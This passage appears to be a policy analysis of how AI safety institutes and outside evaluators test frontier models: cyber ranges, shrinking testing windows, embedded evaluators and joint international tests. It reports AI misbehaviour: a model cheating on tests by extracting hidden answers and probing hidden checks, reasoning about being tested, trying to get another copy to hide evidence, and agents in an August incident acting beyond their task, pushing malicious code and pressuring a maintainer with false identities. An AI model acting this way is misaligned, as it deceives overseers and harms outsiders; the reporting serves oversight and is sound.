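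UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run (an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, though UK AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

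GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out only about two months apart, and on an easier test the difference between them can look small. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another evaluator, Irregular, reports both models' results on a set of individual cyber challenges. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The two evaluators measured somewhat different things, but a score of 94% leaves almost no room for the next model to look much better. Irregular's suite is not saturated everywhere, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52% at evading detection.

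UK AISI's result has important limits, some of which make it less alarming than the headline numbers. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not apply to the public versions. The range had automated protection but no security team to watch for attacks or respond to them. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which might have given a real team time to notice. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and staff had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons.

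A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended. They still had no login details, but UK AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. This makes it hard to know how long the range would have lasted in its intended form. The extra access probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

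UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve them. Zero Energy's difficulty is also unclear. UK AISI cannot say how much harder it is than The Last Ones, and in Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

### How long a new test stays useful

A test that takes months to build has to be hard enough for models that don't exist yet. The doubling time gives a rough idea of how hard. Suppose a test takes b months to build and must stay useful for another u months. By the end of that period, the time horizon of the best models will have doubled (b + u)/d times, so the test needs some tasks of at least this length:

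length of hardest tasks = today's horizon × 2^((b + u)/d)

For example, an institute that needs five months to build a test and wants to use it for a year needs the test to last 17 months from the day work begins. The hardest tasks must then be about 4 times as long as today's horizon if the horizon doubles every 8 months, or about 12 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the best models can now handle two-hour tasks (an invented figure), the institute needs tasks of about nine hours at the slower rate and about 25 hours at the faster one.

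The same formula shows what happens if the designers guess the doubling time wrong. Suppose they expect 4.7 months and make their hardest tasks 12 times as long as today's horizon.

| Actual doubling time | Useful life after five months of building |
|---|---|
| 8 months | about 24 months |
| 4.7 months | about 12 months |
| 3 months | about 6 months |
| 2 months | about 2 months |
| 1.4 months | none |

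The useful life shrinks faster than the doubling time because building the test takes five months in every row. An institute that could build the same test in two months would gain three months of use in each row. In the last row, the test would be useful for about three months instead of not at all.

The formula assumes that designers know today's horizon, which UK AISI has not been able to measure properly since the spring. It also assumes that tasks that take humans longer are harder for models. This is only roughly true, because models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people and have little trouble with others that people find hard. Somebody also has to build and time the long tasks. If three experts each work through ten tasks of 25 hours, the timing alone takes 750 hours, or about 20 working weeks. Long tasks may also need better isolation, which is a concern after the incident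 in UK AISI's laboratory in August.

The most doubtful assumption is that progress is smooth. Companies release models one at a time, and a single release can use up the designers' entire margin. One OpenAI model failed to solve Zero Energy, and another released about two months later solved it in every completed run. UK AISI has not said how long it expected the range to last or given its difficulty in human hours, so nobody can apply the formula exactly to Zero Energy. But if the designers had aimed for the 12-fold margin in the example, horizons would have had to double every 1.4 months to use it up during construction. A sudden jump in ability, helped by the misconfiguration, seems more likely than such a steady pace. Either way, a designer who relied on the 4.7-month trend would have overestimated how long the range would last.

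The Network needs time for its members to agree on a test, in addition to the time needed to build it. If agreement takes six months, the 12-fold margin in the example grows to about 30-fold, and the 4-fold margin to about 7-fold.

Designers can also replace the content of a test instead of making its tasks longer. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older vulnerabilities in training, or the new ones may be harder. The rebuilt test can distinguish between strong models again, but comparing them with older models requires running the older models on it too.

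### Chemistry, biology and software

Models have also overtaken tests in fields other than cyber security. For the Trends Report, UK AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. In biology, models did clearly worse than the experts in 2022 but passed them in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which works out at about 61% of the available marks.

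That still leaves room for improvement, but the human comparison is now much less useful. A score just below the expert level is easy to explain to a minister, but it is much harder to explain what the difference between 61% and 75% means when no human group scores that high. On questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at about 83%, so these questions may also be close to saturation.

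Scores on software tests also rose, from a lower starting point. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. UK AISI also tests skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. On 11 of these tasks, success rates rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tasks are simplified, and the models did worst at the later stages of the process. All these figures are more than a year old, so current models probably score higher.

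Some tests were still difficult for models in 2025. Models could find the pieces of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, in online databases, but they struggled to design one from start to finish. Tests of safeguards have no maximum score when they measure how long an expert needs to get around the protection. For two models released six months apart, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. However, these tests take more staff time as safeguards improve.

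### What a solved test can still do

A test can be useful even if it lasts only one round. On the day that UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The April results, which UK AISI counts among the largest jumps it has seen, also prompted international warnings. To give such advice, a government needs to know that models have passed a certain point, but it can find out later by how much.

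The developer can also use the result. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. OpenAI had placed it in its highest category of cyber risk, and UK AISI's findings supported that rating. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests.

It is harder to show that the public warnings worked. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers had issued security updates at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have made good use of the warning, or abilities seen in a laboratory may take longer to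 turn into real attacks.

The warning about GPT-6 Astra was less timely than the one about its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, but the public did not learn until 1 December that it could solve Zero Energy. Governments may have known earlier, but testers can't get results from a range that takes five months to build until it is ready. By the time this result came out, OpenAI had launched a stronger model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on UK AISI's cyber tests, so a three-month delay uses up much of the time defenders have to prepare.

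A solved test is less informative after the first warning. The next model will probably solve Zero Energy too, and a perfect score won't show whether it is slightly or vastly stronger. Time and cost can show part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. These numbers can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%, and they matter in practice because more people can afford a cheaper attack. But they also depend on the developer's prices and hardware, so a price cut could look like a gain in ability. UK AISI will need harder ranges to find out what the models still can't do, and it said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

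## What it takes to test a model before release

An institute with early access and a hard enough test also needs time to run the test and interpret the results, and it often gets very little. UK AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days to test its successor, Opus 4.6. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks.

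### From access to report

A test begins when the developer gives the testers access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) used the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model generates before it answers. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risks.

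The staff then decide what to look for. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, recommends starting from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how someone could use an AI system to cause harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the test questions should read as if one wrote them, and staff can take them from recorded conversations with such people. A good set of tests also covers several kinds of attack, because a model can do badly in one area of cyber security and well in another. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so staff use a safer task and need evidence that performance on it predicts the dangerous ability.

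UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers, so that it could respond quickly without giving up on depth.

| Tier | What the staff do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks including quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Work on elicitation by hand, develop new attacks, read some of the model's attempts closely and bring in some outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
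| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes compare people working with and without it | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to tests in the next. The light tier is the weak point, because UK AISI describes it as inaccurate and unlikely to show the best a model can do. If it misses a dangerous ability, nobody starts the slower tests that would have found it. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and listed this risk among its open questions.

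Much of the skilled work is elicitation. Staff try different instructions and settings, give the model tools, sometimes train it further on similar tasks, and look for ways around its safeguards. They have to do this on separate tasks from those used for the final score. If they tried 20 sets of instructions on the same ten tasks and reported the best result, part of that result would be luck.

Staff then run the tasks and score the results. Some tasks are easy to score. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, staff hide a piece of text in a computer system and check whether the model finds it. Written answers are harder to score, so experts write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. Staff also need to read at least some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, because the score alone doesn't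 show how the model got it.

Institutes interpret a model's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier models or of people. The human scores depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether participants could use the internet, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard. These choices can affect whether a model appears better or worse than an expert.

The institute then tells the developer what it found. The UK government says UK AISI's findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts. Publication comes last, and the developer may influence what is published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block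 any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When the model cheats or recognises the test

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on reading the transcripts. The model often cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would check its work.

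METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, here at a 50% success rate:

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's earlier results, and at that rate the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

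METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside test is supposed to check.

METR also believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. This makes it harder for institutes to compare results, because two of them could run the same tasks with slightly different instructions and get different amounts of cheating. They would need to use the same instructions and the same rule for counting cheating. Cheating is a concern for the American centre too, and NIST lists a post on the subject on CAISI's research blog.

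A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave better than it would in ordinary use or deliberately do worse to seem less capable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of internal incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy deception and the company reports it to outsiders, it might also catch something worse. But the company might still miss careful deception, as METR acknowledges. If a future model misbehaved much less often, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary test before release.

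### Testing windows and release rates

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The table below shows some of these times and UK AISI's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

| Model | Tester | Documented time |
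|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | UK AISI | 4 days |

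All of these fall short of 20 working days, though GPT-5 comes closest. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators, also says that 20 working days are often necessary for substantially new systems. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies gave similar figures for the longest continuous access they had allowed an outside tester, with more than three weeks in one case and more than two in another.

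The list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed, so it may not be typical. A testing window can overstate the useful time, because the developer may send a new version halfway through. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, got one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the right experiments would have taken a lot of time. Declining was more useful than giving a rushed verdict, but it left Anthropic and the public without an answer.

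By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, three working days is enough to run light tests but not to check and report them properly. The institute has probably automated more of the work since then, but the tasks have also become longer. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the Zero Energy cyber range, so a typical run would leave little more than a day of a three-day window to set up the test and read the transcript. More computers would allow more runs at once but wouldn't shorten each run.

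Developers release models quickly. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). An institute that spent four weeks testing each one would have had, on average, more than two tests of Google models under way at once. It would also have had to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which together launched three models on one day in September.

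A small model or a minor update may need only the light tier, and an institute can save its best staff for the models most likely to do something new. But someone has to decide which models get a full test before seeing any results. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy two months after its predecessor failed, which suggests that this decision is hard.

### Models inside the company

Testing a model before release comes too late for some risks. Companies run new models in training and in their own tests, and they also use them internally, often for long periods, to write code and do research. During that time a model may have access to the company's systems, and an institute that waits for a release version may not know the model exists.

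Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a system built on OpenAI's models found a security hole during a cyber test and used it to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that one of its own tests was the cause, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Apollo points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

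Apollo also argues that the danger depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every internal use or how it responds to alarms. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American institute in 2023 and now runs an AI company, compares testing models to making chips. Testing a finished wafer can show that it has failed, but measuring it after each manufacturing step also shows which step went wrong, early enough to do something about it.

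One alternative is to inspect companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release anything. METR tried this between 16 February and 16 March 2026. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies took part voluntarily. Institutes could do something similar, but their access arrangements mostly cover models close to release, and the EU's AI Act exempts development work before a model goes on the market.

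### The August 2026 incident

Testing a capable model can itself be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber evaluation. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. They stopped the tests within about an hour, and the institute disclosed the incident in August.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and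 that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The institute had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so.

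UK AISI admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. An institute's safety precautions can therefore go out of date, just as its tests can. UK AISI also can't tell whether the agents knew their targets were real. If the agents thought they were in a simulation, awareness of being tested may have made them more dangerous.

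The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, several of its teams restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests and changed how they design them. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity.

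The interruption lasted about nine weeks, counting from the day staff stopped the tests. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than a third in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI together released five models during those weeks, and the institute still tested one of them, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The pause may have contributed to the three-month wait for the public result on Zero Energy.

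The pause was still the right decision. An institute whose safety tests harm strangers would soon lose public support, and probably its access to models. Other institutes will have to pay for similar controls before they can run the same kind of test, and a small team may find that harder than running the test itself. They can at least learn from UK AISI, which published its mistakes in detail and planned an independent review with METR.

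American agencies have also published advice. In October 2026, NIST's CAISSI wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents, including checking the monitors themselves, strengthening containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. The practices would apply to an institute's laboratory as well as a company's.

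### Money and staff

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, but its civilian testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. The American figure leaves out testing by the NSA and other agencies.

METR (2025) wrote in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. CAISSI's whole allocation of $10 million would pay for only two of them.

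Computing time is a fairly small part of the cost of some difficult tests. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per solution, a dozen successful runs on Zero Energy would cost about $5,000. The larger expenses are the five months of work to build the range, the experts who check it, and the security around it. An institute has to pay most of these before it tests any models, and the total is roughly the same whether it tests one model or twenty. This puts a small institute working alone at a serious disadvantage, because with one-eighth of the money it could build only part of a cyber range, which would be of little use.

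Money also affects which staff an institute can hire and keep. Taylor says the original American team was excellent but had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies, which he now considers the main mistake of 2023. The plan also included a consortium of more than 200 organisations that shared practices on subjects such as child safety and biological defence, and he thinks this part worked well. Such a consortium can spread good methods, but it doesn't replace staff who can spend three weeks testing an unreleased model.

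### CAISSI and the White House

The American centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

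In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The plan is consistent with the informal reporting line to the White House that ABC News described in November, citing two former officials.

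There is a good argument for placing the centre closer to the president. A finding is more useful if the person who can act on it hears about it quickly, and the June executive order had given the centre no role. Supporters also hope the change will bring more attention and perhaps more money, which could matter more than formal independence to a body with a small budget and no permanent leader.

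Critics worry that political staff could change or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Foreign partners also have reason to worry, because Cairncross leads the office that asked companies in September not to give UK AISI new models before the American review. If he also helps to run CAISSI, he may influence both its findings and when UK AISI can check them.

No national institute is fully independent of its government. UK AISI is part of a ministry too, but it publishes results that outsiders can examine, including embarrassing ones such as the August incident. When an institute stops publishing, its partners can't tell whether it has found nothing or is withholding something secret or inconvenient.

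The centre still publishes some guidance. Besides the October advice on incidents, it released a draft guide on 24 November to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model helps people. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. The guide could save other institutes a lot of work, because uplift studies need human participants and careful design, and UK AISI put them in its slowest tier. But Canada and Japan can't learn from the guide how the latest American model performed on such a test.

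Taylor wants CAISSI to publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones. One objection is that adversaries would learn what they need to evade. He replies that the encryption methods that protect government systems are public, and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison works for test methods but less well for test questions, because a test can lose its value once its questions appear in a model's training data, whereas encryption is supposed to stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. An institute could avoid much of this problem by publishing its methods and results and keeping some questions secret.

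### Evaluators outside government

Private and nonprofit evaluators could do some of the work that institutes have no staff for. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, where they can use company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

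In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the removals and describe in general terms what was missing.

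Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing ways to speed up AI research is unlikely to improve safety. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

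OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, and two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
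- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Each group negotiated its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms of its pilot. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

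Apollo has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It needs this right because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

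Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms of the next round will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions, since these are pilots.

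The broader criticism is that these evaluators cannot hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't ask them to leave.

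METR is funded by donations, though companies give it free access to models, and its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest it can't avoid. It doesn't claim to be a regulator. The disagreement is about whether an informed outsider without formal power can change what a company does. Public reports can help by bringing pressure from employees, customers and legislators, but a company can still ignore the reports. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an alternative, an industry-funded body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would have the industry test its own models.

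Outside evaluators give governments more capacity, but less than the number of announcements suggests, because the same few organisations keep appearing in them. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, advises the EU's AI Office, partners with UK AISI and was due to review the August incident. An evaluator with six people at one company can't have them work at another at the same time. Evaluators can extend their work through software, and METR (2026) reports that at least one government unit uses Hawk, its free platform for running large numbers of tests.

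An institute can rely on an outside evaluator only if it can see the evidence. Transluce will give its uncensored findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't mention any government. Sending the same version in confidence to UK AISI or CAISI would let either institute check the reasoning without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

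## What joint tests between countries have found

In a joint test, institutes from several countries test the same model, mainly to see whether their methods give the same results. The Network has published three such exercises, the last in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
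|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) |
| Other participants | Other members commented on the plans and results | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; the US helped with the cyber part | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
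| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, two in each part |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | Harmful requests, cyber tasks | Agent tasks involving fraud and leaks of private data, cyber tasks |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |

### How a joint test works

The language part of the third exercise was the most elaborate. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the institutes divided the work:

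1. The members chose the risks and the models and took most of the tasks from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. Most of the public test sets were made for agents, but some tasks came from tests of chatbots, so staff turned questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions to do it.
2. Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, usually by machine first, and native speakers corrected the result. They also had to translate parts of the simulated tools that the agents would use.
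3. Singapore ran the tasks in every language with its own test software, Moonshot.
4. Two other AI models, called judges, read the record of each attempt and marked it as a pass or a fail. Native speakers at the institutes marked the same records, following a guide from Singapore, and their marks counted as the result.
5. The members compared the languages, the models, and the human and automated marks, and tried to explain the differences.

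Translation took a lot of work. Each language needed its own version of 156 tasks and 132 tools, and a tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Some details also had to be changed to make sense locally. For the Hindi version, Singapore's staff replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service in the Kenyan tasks, with Airtel Money.

### When institutes get different scores

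The first exercise was much simpler, but the institutes still got different results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

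| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank to 1.6 points, so most of the original gap came from the testing method rather than the model.

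The 9.4-point gap on the reading test also came from the method, but nobody had made a mistake. The American team had put more work into elicitation, while the basic instructions may be closer to how most people use a model. If a government had set a threshold of 80 for this test, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

The institutes knew that the maths and reading tests were probably saturated, but accepted this because they were studying the process. They concluded that partners should agree on their methods before they start, for instance by registering the plan of an experiment.

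### Inspect and shared settings

Institutes can avoid some of these differences by using the same software. UK AISI's test software, Inspect, runs the tasks and records what the model did in a standard format that staff elsewhere can read and analyse. The institute made Inspect open source in 2024 (UK AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*), so other institutes can use it without asking permission. In the first exercise the teams used both Inspect and Moonshot, partly to see how well the two worked together.

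For the cyber part of the second exercise, the members agreed on the settings beforehand and the UK ran all the tests in Inspect. Mistral Large made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. This came to 800 attempts on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and 130,000 on a set of prompts from France. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the common format made the review faster. But because only the UK ran the tests, this part could not show whether another institute would have got the same results.

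The third exercise came closer to that. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks called Intercode. They began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time. Their version of Cybench came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part.

Most of the changes had little effect on the models' success rates. The main exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When staff raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's key findings list Model F as the sensitive one, but this looks like a mistake, since the statistical analysis points to Model E.) Seah and colleagues suspect that other settings had already limited the randomness of Model F's output. Two institutes using different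 default temperatures could therefore get similar scores for Model F but different scores for Model E.

The number of attempts also mattered, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. Testing each task only once could easily give a misleading result. The uncertainty stopped shrinking noticeably after about five attempts, which suggests that institutes could make five attempts instead of ten on similar tasks. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, though stronger models can benefit much more from a larger one.

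Shared software can also spread errors. One Intercode task told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of similar technical problems, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The models could often have found another way to solve the task, so these problems don't explain all the failures. But three institutes that run the same faulty task will agree on a result that is too low, so it is useful for at least one institute to build its own version of an important test.

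### Differences between languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Native speakers judged how the two models responded to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and to prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions, for example to make it reveal a password). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, by no more than about 10–15%.

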